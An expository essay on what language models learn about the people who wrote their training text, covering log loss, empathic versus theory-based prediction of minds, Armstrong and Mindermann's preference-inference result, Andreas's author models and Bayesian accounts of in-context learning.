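# What language models learn about the people who wrote their training text

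## The question and what is needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. People wrote most of that text, and what people write depends on what they know, want, fear and take for granted. A program that predicts their writing well must have picked up something about them. The form of that knowledge is in dispute. The program may have come to work somewhat like a human mind, and predict people by doing what they do. Or it may hold something closer to a scientist's theory of human behaviour, which could be very accurate while working in ways no person does.

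A short message to a letting agent shows why the writer matters at all:

> The boiler has been off since Tuesday. I have rung you three times, and three times your colleague has promised to ring back. I have a baby in the

The next word could be "flat", "house", "apartment" or "building". Someone who has "rung" an agent is probably British, so "flat" is more likely than "apartment". The next sentence depends on more than dialect. The writer is a tenant who believes the agent is stalling and is angry but has so far stayed polite, so a threat to withhold rent is more likely than a joke. A predictor that misses all of this can still produce grammatical English, but it will often be wrong about what this tenant writes.

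Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give a richer example in *The Persona Selection Model*. They had a Claude model continue a story in which Linda hopes her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior job. She doesn't know that David wants the job himself. In the model's continuation, he writes her a lukewarm reference. The researchers argue that writing this requires a model of what Linda and David each believe and want, and of the story's implied author. One good continuation is weak evidence for that, since the jealous colleague is a stock plot. But in stories, quarrels and forum threads, what happens next often depends on who knows what, and a predictor that couldn't track this would repeatedly make mistakes.

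### How a language model learns

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. Each token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. At each point in a text, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly receives the start of a document and gives these probabilities. Each time, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

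The algorithm reduces the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Suppose the tenant's next word is "flat", and that "flat" is a single token. A model that didn't use the clue "rung" might give "flat" a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 2 bits, because −log₂ 0.25 = 2. A model that used the clue might give it 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that was nearly sure of "apartment" and gave "flat" only 0.01 would have a loss of about 6.6 bits. Unwarranted confidence can therefore add a lot to the loss, and over many predictions a model minimizes its loss by giving each word its true probability.

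Losses add up along a text. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

−log₂ p(x₁…xₙ) = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

The bits correspond to actual file size. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain that lowering the log loss is the same task as shortening the file into which the text could be packed. The packing method, arithmetic coding, divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per possible token, each as wide as the token's probability. It picks the segment of the true token, divides that segment in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final segment then identifies the whole document, and a wide segment takes fewer digits to specify than a narrow one. The compression program gzip, which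 mostly exploits repeated strings, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size. The 7-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 2 reduced it to 8.9%, not counting the model itself, which is many times larger than the text. The gap reflects everything Llama 2 had learned about English, about the world and about how encyclopedia editors write, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

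Small savings on each word add up because pretraining runs over trillions of tokens. If a clue about writers saves a thousandth of a bit per token on average, it saves ten billion bits over ten trillion tokens. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, without computing this total. A change that helps on one batch and hurts on the next tends to cancel out, while a change that helps slightly on almost every batch accumulates. This is how a network can come to track a writer's country, age or mood even though no one labelled the texts with them. A network has limited capacity, though, so it may never learn to use a clue that rarely changes the next word.

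Small differences in average loss can accompany large differences in ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the average loss per token as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The test text was the company's own code, so the numbers are only indirect evidence of how well these models predict people. The loss also cannot fall to zero. *Know Your Limits* (2025), a paper on estimating the unpredictability of text, attributes this to the writer's freedom to continue in more than one way at most points. Even a perfect model of the tenant would leave some chance for "house". OpenAI does not know how much of the remaining loss comes from this freedom and how much a better model could remove by learning more about writers.

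A base model is a network that has only been pretrained. It continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or more questions if the text looks like the start of an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, in which they show it conversations between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights to make the assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the highly rated ones.

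Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. His comparison of three OpenAI models shows how much that later stage can add. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss of 0.90 to two decimal places, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of ability that Anthropic uses, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. So a finding about an assistant need not hold for its base model, and most arguments about what prediction alone produces are about base models.

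### Two ways to predict a mind

Suppose Alice has just learned that a colleague took credit for her work, and a friend wants to guess what she will do. The friend imagines being in her position, feels some of the anger and an urge to send a cutting message to the whole office, and predicts that Alice will send one. The prediction comes from the friend's own brain going into a state something like Alice's, not from a theory of anger. Empathic modelling is predicting another mind in this way, by running one's own machinery as if in that mind's place.

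Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a reason why people do this in *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A brain is too complicated to work out from the outside in a lifetime, but each person has a brain that resembles the other person's and can put it into a similar state. The method is therefore less accurate when the two brains are less alike.

A meteorologist who predicts a storm has no such shortcut. The meteorologist puts pressure, temperature and humidity into a set of equations, and the calculation does not work the way a storm does. Non-empathic modelling predicts a person in the same way, using an outside theory of behaviour that does not work the way the person works. Human beings do this too. The friend may remember that Alice always goes silent when she is furious, and drop the prediction about the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* makes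 much the same distinction, between inferring that someone is sad from what one knows about depression and knowing somehow "from the inside" how that person feels. It adds that the common term "cognitive empathy" often covers any ability to tell what others think and feel, however one does it. A language model could have a great deal of cognitive empathy in that sense without doing any empathic modelling.

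Modelling is empathic when the predictor uses the same machinery that produces its own reactions. Detail alone doesn't make it empathic, since a weather program may step through a storm minute by minute, and an outside theory of Alice could step through her thoughts one at a time. The comparison is awkward for a base model, which only predicts and has no obvious anger of its own to use. For such a network, the nearest question is whether the computation that predicts an angry person works the way anger works in a person. Once post-training has turned the network into an assistant, one can also ask whether that same computation drives what the assistant does.

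The example of predicting an angry Alice comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that language models are more like the meteorologist. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can use their own brains as templates for predicting others only because all human brains share a basic structure, whereas a network starts out resembling nobody and has to learn to predict a great variety of people from scratch.

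Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They write that people imagine themselves into someone's situation, whereas language models pick likely words based on patterns in data. They allow that a model might still equal or surpass people's accuracy. That seems right, but the contrast they draw is too quick. "Picking likely words" describes the task the network was trained on, and the network might perform that task through a process much like imagining. Their better evidence comes from experiments by Tomer Ullman in 2023. Language models of the time correctly predicted that a person would be misled by a wrong label on an opaque container, but they predicted the same when the container was transparent. Anyone who pictured standing in front of a clear jar would hardly make that error. The result is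 some evidence against empathic modelling in those models, but little evidence about later ones.

Caring about someone is separate from both ways of predicting them. Philosophers and psychologists usually call it sympathy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its link with empathy as contingent. A swindler may feel his way into a widow's loneliness in order to exploit it, and a doctor may care a good deal about a patient whose condition she knows only from textbooks. Yudkowsky suspects that in human evolution sympathy grew out of the mechanisms for empathy, which would explain why people so often have both. Even if he is right, that history is specific to humans, so evidence that a model predicts people empathically or from the outside would not show whether it wishes them well or is indifferent to them.

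### Three senses of "human-like"

People who disagree about whether language models are human-like often mean different things by "human-like". A model is human-like in output if the text it produces matches what people write. It is human-like in representation if its internal concepts match people's, so that things people find similar are also close together inside the network. It is human-like in process if its computation works the way people's does.

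Multiplication shows that two systems can match in output, representation or process without matching in all three. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild with a pencil both give 9,716 for 347 × 28, but the calculator works with ones and zeros and never writes down a row of partial products. Someone with an abacus represents the numbers much as the child does, in columns of units, tens and hundreds, but goes through different steps. A second child may use the same process as the first but forget to carry a digit and get a different answer.

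The usual mistake with language models is to argue from the first sense to the third. *LLMorphism (2026)* is about people who come to see their own minds as language models. It argues that similar language does not entail similar thinking, whether one reasons from people to models or from models to people.

It is harder to get evidence that models represent things as people do. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared models with a large collection of human judgements about which things in a set of three are alike. Models that did well on some standard tests of ability also tended to match people's judgements better, but no single test accounted for all the differences between models, so a model's skill is an imperfect guide to how it arranges its concepts. Other studies compare a model's internal activity with recordings from human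 brains. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) argues that a correlation between the two shows that models have captured important dimensions of language, but not that models and brains share a mechanism. Showing a shared mechanism would take more, such as a match that holds across tasks, languages and individuals and that simpler word statistics cannot explain.

Errors might help with this difficulty, since a system that works differently ought to fail differently. Some models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues warn against reading too much into such errors. A novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, and the mistake reveals a gap in the novelist's knowledge without showing that the characters are anything other than people. That is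 fair, but if every odd error can count as a failed attempt at a human character, errors can no longer be evidence against the idea that the model is attempting one.

The two distinctions are connected because empathic modelling requires similar processes. A modeller can use its own machinery in place of another person's only where the two work alike. A non-empathic model could still match people in output and, to a large extent, in representation. For example, a good theory of human beings built from the outside would presumably need a concept of resentment, and might well place it near envy.

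### Why the answer matters

Developers cannot train an assistant on every situation it will meet. They train it on some and rely on it to generalise, that is, to behave sensibly in the rest. Suppose a company rewards its assistant for admitting mistakes in code. Will the assistant also admit a mistake in medical advice? With a human employee, we would have some basis for guessing, because we have long experience of how honesty in one part of a person's life goes with honesty in another. If assistants inherit a human-like process from the base models they are built on, that experience applies to them too.

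If they do not, it carries over less securely, though it may still be useful. A network with a good outside theory of honest people could apply it to the medical case and produce just what an honest person would say, as long as the theory is right about that case and still determines the network's words. The network could also have learned something narrower, for instance that admissions of error belong in conversations about code. Training on code alone would not distinguish the two, so the developer would only find out later which one the network had learned.

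Yudkowsky and Soares expect the likeness to be a performance, and compare the model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without getting drunk. Marks and colleagues propose instead that an assistant is best understood as one of the many characters a base model learns to simulate, so the right way to predict it is often to reason about it as one would about a person. They are unsure how complete that account is. Both sides distinguish the network from the person whose words it produces, but they disagree about how far the character governs what the whole system does.

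## Before language models: why a simple explanation of behaviour need not be a human one

From the 1960s, most philosophers and psychologists studying how people predict one another assumed that people draw on a large stock of general knowledge about minds, much of it unspoken. People know, for example, that others act on what they believe and want, and that a man who hasn't noticed the wet floor won't walk round it. This view is called theory theory. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman took the word "theory" literally and argued in 1992 that a child's understanding of minds is a theory, which the child revises when it fails, much as a scientist would.

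Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed an alternative, simulation theory, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman and others developed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* describes it as the view that people predict someone's decision by making it themselves in a "pretend" context. They then need no general information about how minds work, because they use their own. Metapsychology's review of Goldman's book *Simulating Minds* compares the two theories to two ways of finding out whether a bridge is strong enough. An engineer can calculate the answer from the laws of physics, or can test a scale model in a wind tunnel, which is informative only if the model behaves like the bridge.

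Modelling another person is empathic if it works by simulation and non-empathic if it works by applying a theory. So if people understand each other by applying a theory, as theory theory holds, much of everyday human mind-reading is non-empathic. In that case, a language model with an outside theory of people would predict them roughly as they predict each other, and any deep difference would be in what produces the model's own reactions, if it has any.

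The two theories predict different mistakes. Suppose shoppers choosing from a row of identical socks tend to take the pair on the far right, and nobody knows this. Someone who predicts a shopper's choice by simulation should get it right because they share the quirk, while someone who uses a theory that leaves it out should get it wrong. Philosophers have not settled which account fits people better. *Folk psychology: simulation or tacit theory* (2011), a reprinted paper, finds none of Gordon's and Goldman's arguments convincing and calls simulation theory very implausible on the evidence of its time. But in 2017 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed simulation as one of the main approaches.

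In his January 2009 essay "Sympathetic Minds", Yudkowsky favoured the view that people understand others by simulating them, but he argued that a machine need not do the same. A human brain cannot quickly rewire itself, so it has to predict others with the machinery it already has. A computer program could model a human separately from its own state, using different algorithms if those worked better. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could treat people as complicated machines with levers, and it would have no reason to feel anything when they smiled.

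This shows that accurate prediction without empathy is possible, but not that a learning system would end up predicting that way. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that can divide its work into separate processes. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, an essay mainly about brains, points out that a mind with separate concepts for itself and for everyone else would need at least twice the storage and twice the data, which favours sharing concepts. *Against empathy-by-default* replies that brains routinely attach quite different feelings to situations that are alike in some ways. Both points could hold, since a system might use one concept of pain for everybody and still react only to its own pain.

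### Measuring simplicity in bits

Arguments about which explanation is more economical need a measure of economy. The usual formal one treats a hypothesis h as a computer program and counts its length in bits, L(h). A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive:

w(h) = 2^(−L(h))

Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program that is 10 bits longer starts with about a thousandth of it. When data D arrive, the weight is multiplied by the probability that h gave to those data. Taking minus the logarithm of the result gives a sum:

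L(h) − log₂ p(D | h)

This is the length of a two-part code, which uses some bits to state the hypothesis and the rest to encode the data given that hypothesis. The second term is the log loss summed over all the data. The best hypothesis gives the shortest total code.

Suppose a man has either soup or a sandwich for lunch every day. The hypothesis that he tosses a fair coin might take 10 bits to write down. The hypothesis that he has soup when it rains and a sandwich when it doesn't, with one exception in every ten days, might take 50. Recording each lunch then takes 1 more bit under the coin hypothesis and, for someone who knows the weather, about 0.47 bits on average under the rain hypothesis. After 20 days, the total is 30 bits for the coin hypothesis and 59 for the rain hypothesis. After 1,000 days, the totals are 1,010 and 519, so the rain hypothesis gives a much shorter description.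 A list of all 1,000 lunches would need no extra bits to record them, but the list itself would take about 1,000 bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the number of bits it takes to describe one language in the other, but the choice of languages can make that constant arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for a full account of human wants and weaknesses, and there is no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language that rules this out. Training a neural network does not apply this measure, though experiments have found that real networks have simplicity biases of their own.

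### One woman, one cake, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a simplicity prior could recover people's preferences from their behaviour. They presented their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. It examines inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their actions. Most of these methods assume that the person acts rationally apart from random mistakes. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the method has to infer the goals and the mistakes together.

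The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which states what the person does in each situation. All of the person's rationality and biases are in the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows.

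Suppose Nora eats the cake in her fridge every evening, and every morning tells her sister she wishes she hadn't. Most people would explain this by saying that she cares about feeling well but gives in to temptation. The cake might be worth 0.2 to her in the evening and −0.3 the next morning, for a total of −0.1. When she plans, she counts the next day at half its value, so in the evening the cake looks worth 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. She therefore eats it, and her complaint the next morning is sincere.

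At least four other pairs predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a helper serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Counts tomorrow at half value | Feeling well matters more than cake | Take the cake away |
| Perfectly rational | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Nora actually does, 0 for anything else | Let her carry on |
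| Perfectly anti-rational | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop her eating the cake, and stop her complaining |
| Indifferent | Outputs what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Ordinary, with signs reversed | Counts tomorrow at half value, then picks the worst option | Feeling ill matters more than going without cake | Serve more cake |

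In the reversed pair, eating the cake now is worth −0.2 in the evening and +0.3 the next morning. Counting the morning at half value, the total is −0.05. This is worse than the 0 for leaving the cake alone, so a planner that picks the worst option also eats it.

Observing more behaviour cannot distinguish these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, or go away once the observer has seen the person in enough environments. This one remains even when the observer knows what Nora would do in every possible situation.

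A simplicity prior doesn't help much here, although giving simpler hypotheses more weight usually makes results of this kind stop mattering. The shortest compatible pair, of whatever kind, has some length of K bits, and running it gives Nora's policy. The indifferent pair adds an instruction to output that policy regardless of reward, plus a reward of zero. The rational pair adds a reward function that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't, plus a short loop that picks the action with the largest value. The anti-rational pair is the rational pair with two minus signs added. These additions take some number of bits, c, which in a reasonable language is small and doesn't grow with Nora's complexity, so all three odd pairs have at most K + c bits. Reversing both signs in the ordinary pair also takes few bits, so it and its opposite have nearly the same length. Penalizing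 running time doesn't change much, since the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### How much of this is proved

The proof shows that the odd pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that they are shorter than the ordinary explanation. Under the weight 2^(−L), a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely, so a pair can be nearly as short as the shortest one and still be far less likely. Concluding that a simplicity prior picks the wrong pair also requires assuming that the ordinary explanation is much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally.

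The paper's main argument is that the ordinary pair has to specify how far a person falls short of their own goals in every situation. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in different ways, and some people change their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument. All this looks like information beyond the behaviour itself. The paper adds that thinkers have been trying to define rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to do it.

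One reader objected online that the ordinary explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The most compact program for Nora might contain something like her wishes and her weakness for cake, in which case a search for short programs would find the ordinary pair first, and the odd pairs would only be longer versions of it. Armstrong replied by comparing the explanations to compressed files. A file that unpacks into one picture will normally be smaller than a file that unpacks into the same picture and a second complicated one. Here the first picture is Nora's behaviour and the second is a catalogue of her biases. The second file can be as small as the first only if the catalogue follows from the behaviour in some simple way, and nobody has found such a way.

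The objection still seems to me to hold despite this answer. Nobody has a short program even for human behaviour, so failing to find one that also yields the biases is weak evidence.

### Byrnes's reply and Armstrong's later view

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made a different complaint in an online exchange with Armstrong. He argued that people are not agents who pursue a reward and sometimes slip, so it is unsurprising that there is no best way to describe them as such. On this view, the problem is the class of models rather than Occam's razor. Byrnes would start with a model that simply predicts people, then label some clear cases of wanting and let the system form a loose concept around them. A new factory worker learns a colleague's made-up word for a machine fault in much the same way, from the noise and the loose belt that usually go with it. Byrnes thought even aliens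 could learn "wants to take a walk" like this, with some borderline cases.

Armstrong replied that the paper covers any sort of agent with a reward, however irrational. That is correct, but it partly supports Byrnes, because a planner can be any function and so the framework rules nothing out. Byrnes's procedure is also consistent with the theorem, because the labels add information that the behaviour lacks. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong's list of consequences of the paper, allows for this. It rules out learning preferences without supervision, and Armstrong guesses that a few added assumptions would probably be enough.

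He calls these normative assumptions, and one candidate is that expressions of regret are truthful. *Normative assumptions* tests this on a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone and then says whether they are happy with it. Applied to Nora, the assumption rules out the rational pair, in which she wanted both the cake and the complaint, as well as the indifferent and reversed pairs. It does not rule out the anti-rational pair, in which Nora hates eating cake, would also hate to admit it, and fails to avoid either. Armstrong found that the same kind of pair remains in the sword case, where the person wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails.

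In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong went further and argued that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others place on them. People agree on the interpretation because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. With that machinery, the ordinary explanation of Nora takes very little extra description, much as it would in a programming language built around human wants. An agent without it would have to spell everything out. Armstrong compared this to explaining thunder. "Thor is angry" feels simple to people, though it is a far more complex explanation than electromagnetism. The commenter Veedrac objected that one can also map temperatures onto numbers in any order, and nobody concludes that temperature is a matter of interpretation. The objection has force against the claim that preferences aren't real, but it doesn't affect the point about description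 length.

By 2022 Armstrong sounded more hopeful that an AI could find human concepts. In an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he imagined an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The concept that best fits its data is "videos of happy people". Actual human happiness fits slightly less well, but much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so he thought an AI with a good model of the world should find it without great difficulty. He said he strongly believed this but had not proved it.

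### What the theorem means for a predictor

The paper assumes that the observer already predicts the person perfectly. Even then, it is still difficult to work out what Nora wants. So the theorem shows that a system can predict people without having found the human way of dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes. It does not show that a good predictor will fail to find that division, or that some other division would predict better.

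*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another of Armstrong's essays, makes the point with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could favour general relativity over the angel theory, because the two make the same predictions. The same is true of the five explanations of Nora. If five language models each used a different one and gave the same probabilities, they would have the same log loss on every text, so the loss alone could not favour any of them in training. Which explanation a network learned would depend on its structure, its starting weights and the path training took.

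The essay also separates two uses of Occam's razor: choosing between theories that can never differ in their predictions, and choosing between theories that agree so far but may differ later. The theorem is about the first. A language model in training mostly faces the second, since it sees a sample of what people write and has to predict text it hasn't seen. Suppose someone offers Nora a lock for the fridge. A record of her evenings with the cake doesn't help predict her answer, but the ordinary explanation suggests she may well accept. Concepts like temptation and regret can therefore improve predictions enough to justify the bits they take up. But a rule that people who complain about a habit usually accept help with it could do the same without referring to what Nora wants.

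Even a predictor that found the ordinary explanation might hold it as a theory, in the way theory theorists think people do, without being tempted by anything itself. Its predictions would not reveal this. Armstrong and Mindermann give a case where looking inside would help. A poker player with a very strong hand calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites and the action is the same, but in the first case her program estimates her chances from the cards, and in the second from her opponent's confidence. Anyone who could read the program would know which it was, provided that the variable labelled "cards" really tracked the cards.

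## 2022: language models described as models of writers

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these, or change them and see what it writes next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) draws on experiments of this kind to argue that language models represent the people behind their text. Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, was answering a common objection that a model trained only on text has no direct evidence of what any writer believed or wanted, so it is unclear how it could model people's purposes in writing.

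He claims that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a partial and approximate representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, and of the people mentioned in it. He also claims that this representation affects what the model writes, much as a speaker's intentions affect what the speaker says. The part of a network's state that represents the writer and affects the output in this way is its author model. It represents the text producer, meaning whatever process wrote the text, which is usually one person but sometimes a committee or a program.

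In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. Given a prompt (the text to continue) in which Pat is a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. Given a prompt in which Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is wrong. But given a sentence in which the writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, the same model continued that she always made it for them in childhood. Andreas blames such errors on a failure to model a writer with coherent beliefs and goals.

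### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia, so that he knew who had written each article. It has three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even statements that contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists statements that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them.

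An article by an A-type author is consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so tracking the author helps to predict the rest of the article. Andreas trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. After five tokens, it correctly identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. The best possible score is about 97.9% if each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. In that case, one O-type article in sixteen will start with five statements from the same set by chance, and it can't yet be distinguished from an A-type or B-type article.

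A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles. It then produced A-type text 89% of the time. He did not conclude that the network was an A-type author, because without this intervention it imitated different types of author from one article to the next, and its articles together expressed no consistent view of the encyclopedia's world.

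Real writers don't list facts at random. For them, Andreas borrowed the belief-desire-intention model from philosophy, in which a person with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D),  I ~ p(I | B, D),  U ~ p(U | I)

The symbol "~" means "drawn at random from". Training text contains only the utterances, but predicting them can depend on the scheme's other variables. For example, a plausible continuation of "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on what else a person with this very rare belief would believe. Andreas calls the scheme a simplification, since moods also shape what people write, and some online text comes from programs with no intentions.

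His evidence from more realistic models came from networks far smaller than today's. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased and predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When they held that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews.

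In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues studied language models processing text adventures and laboratory instructions. Their probes recovered the state of objects with up to 97% accuracy, even where the text only implied it. When they edited the model's representation of a full beaker to indicate that the beaker was empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas counts this as a representation of belief. But people who write laboratory instructions normally have true beliefs about the beaker, so the experiment cannot show whether the network represented those beliefs or the beaker's actual state.

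The third experiment used questions whose most common answer online is wrong. Stephanie Lin and colleagues found that models answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully about the questions, raised this, but only to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained facts relevant to the questions, so the models evidently could already answer some of them correctly, and whether they did depended on who seemed to be answering.

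Andreas describes these results as narrow slices of belief and desire, and researchers have since measured much more directly what larger models infer about a writer. He also says he is not calling the models human-like in any general sense. In his view, they have beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's route-planning software does. His framework would fit a model that uses an outside theory of people at least as well as one that runs a human-like process. A network with separate variables for beliefs, desires and intentions would contain something close to what theory theorists say people use to predict one another.

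### The sum over possible writers

For a predictor that is unsure who wrote a text, probability theory gives an exact rule. If a stands for a type of author, then

P(next token | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next token | a, text)

The predictor works out what each type of author would write next and averages the answers, giving more weight to the likelier types. The weight P(a | text) is the posterior, the probability that the author is of type a given the text so far. It comes from Bayes' rule, the same multiplication that updates a simplicity prior:

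P(a | text) ∝ P(text | a) × P(a)

Here the prior P(a) is the share of all text that authors of type a write, and "∝" means the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose nurses are 10% of writers. At a certain point in a message, a nurse writes "shift" with probability 0.02 and anyone else with probability 0.002. The next word is "ward" with probability 0.03 for a nurse and 0.001 for anyone else, whatever came before. Before reading "shift", a predictor should give "ward" this probability:

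0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0039

After "shift", the probability that the writer is a nurse rises from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.002) ≈ 0.53

and the probability of "ward" rises to

0.53 × 0.03 + 0.47 × 0.001 ≈ 0.016

If "ward" comes next, the log loss is 5.9 bits instead of 8.0. Usually some other word comes next, and then the log loss is about 0.018 bits higher because the predictor raised the probability of "ward". On average, the log loss for this one prediction falls by about 0.016 bits. If "ward" appears, the probability that the writer is a nurse rises again, to about 0.97.

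A network could make the same prediction with no variable for occupation, from how often "ward" follows "shift". For a single pair of words, that would be easier. But a hundred words typical of nurses form about 10,000 ordered pairs, while one shared variable needs only a hundred links from words to the variable and a hundred back. The variable might represent hospitals as a topic rather than the writer, since a patient's daughter might also write about wards. An author model helps more than a topic variable when the same writer changes topic, for instance when the nurse starts complaining about her landlord.

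*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had already used the same kind of sum to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although its developers had not trained it specifically to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues suggest that it had learned the pattern of short biographies, which go from name to nationality to occupation, and that the examples made this pattern the most likely. Their hidden variable, which they call a concept, belongs to the whole document and need not describe a person. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning and describes a later one in which the model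 infers something like a topic.

Their proof compares each rival concept θ with the correct concept θ*. After n examples, the rival's likelihood relative to the correct one is

exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

If rₙ settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Similarly, if the odds that a writer is a nurse start at 1 to 9, and each clue is ten times more likely to come from a nurse, the odds become 10 to 9 after one clue and 100 to 9 after two. A list of examples is an odd document, though, because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the weight still concentrates on the correct concept if each example provides more information about it than these jumps take away. The proof applies to documents generated by a simple random process that moves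 between hidden states and emits a token at each step.

They also trained networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger networks learned better from the examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. So two networks can predict their training text equally well and still differ in how well they infer a hidden concept from an unusual prompt.

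Trained language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on getting expert knowledge out of language models, cites an experiment that tested them for the martingale property, a consequence of Bayes' rule. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of their possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by probability. For example, someone who gives a bent coin a 60% chance of heads can move to 62% after heads and 57% after tails, because 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 57 = 60. The language models' forecasts did not have this property. The sum over writers therefore describes the predictions that pretraining rewards, which a real network only approximates.

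### Simulators and simulacra

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a writer using the name janus proposed that models like GPT-3 are best understood as simulators. AI safety researchers had mostly imagined agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions truthfully and genies that carry out orders. A base model instead predicts how a text continues, so if a character in a story would get a sum wrong, the wrong answer is the better prediction.

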